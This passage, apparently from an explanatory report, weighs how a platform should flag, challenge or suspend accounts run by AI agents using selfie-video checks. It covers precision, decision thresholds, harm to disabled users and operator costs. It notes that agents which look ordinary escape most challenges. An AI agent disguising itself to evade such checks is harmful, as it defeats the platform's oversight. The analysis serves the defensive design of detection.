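| Suspend every flagged account | 18,000 | 49,000 | 0 | 27% |
| Challenge every flagged account | 10,800 | 1,470 | 49,000 | 88% |
| Challenge every account | 12,000 | 29,400 | 980,000 | 29% |

Challenging only the flagged accounts stops nearly as many agents as challenging everyone, with a twentieth of the burden on real people. But some real people will refuse to send a video of their face. If another 5% of those challenged refuse, the number wrongly stopped rises from 1,470 to 3,920, and precision falls to 73%.

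The platform also has to choose how suspicious an account must be before challenging or suspending it. Suppose stopping an agent does ten times as much good as an unnecessary challenge does harm, and a challenge stops 60% of agents. Challenging an account is then worthwhile if the chance that an agent runs it is above about 14%. If a wrongful suspension does 100 times as much harm as an unnecessary challenge, suspending the account is better than challenging it only if that chance is above about 96%. These thresholds make sense only if the detector's scores are accurate probabilities, which they often aren't.

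The 3% failure rate may also understate how often the check fails for people a detector flags. People who use assistive technology can look automated, and the same disabilities may make it hard for them to hold a phone steady or turn their head on request. The detector and the face check would then make mistakes about the same people. *Take, manage & use a selfie video* describes Google's system as a way to confirm that bots didn't create or use an account for abuse. A person who fails two completed attempts has to wait 30 days to try again. A platform should let a flagged user keep the account while a person reviews the case.

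The detector's score determines how often an operator has to pay for an identity check. If passing costs $20 and the platform challenges 30% of agent accounts each month, the average account's running cost rises by $6, and its total monthly cost at a 20% ban rate rises from $7.78 to $15.28. An agent that looks ordinary enough to avoid most challenges also avoids most of that cost. The platform can counter this by also challenging a small random sample of accounts, which would let it estimate how many agents its detector misses.
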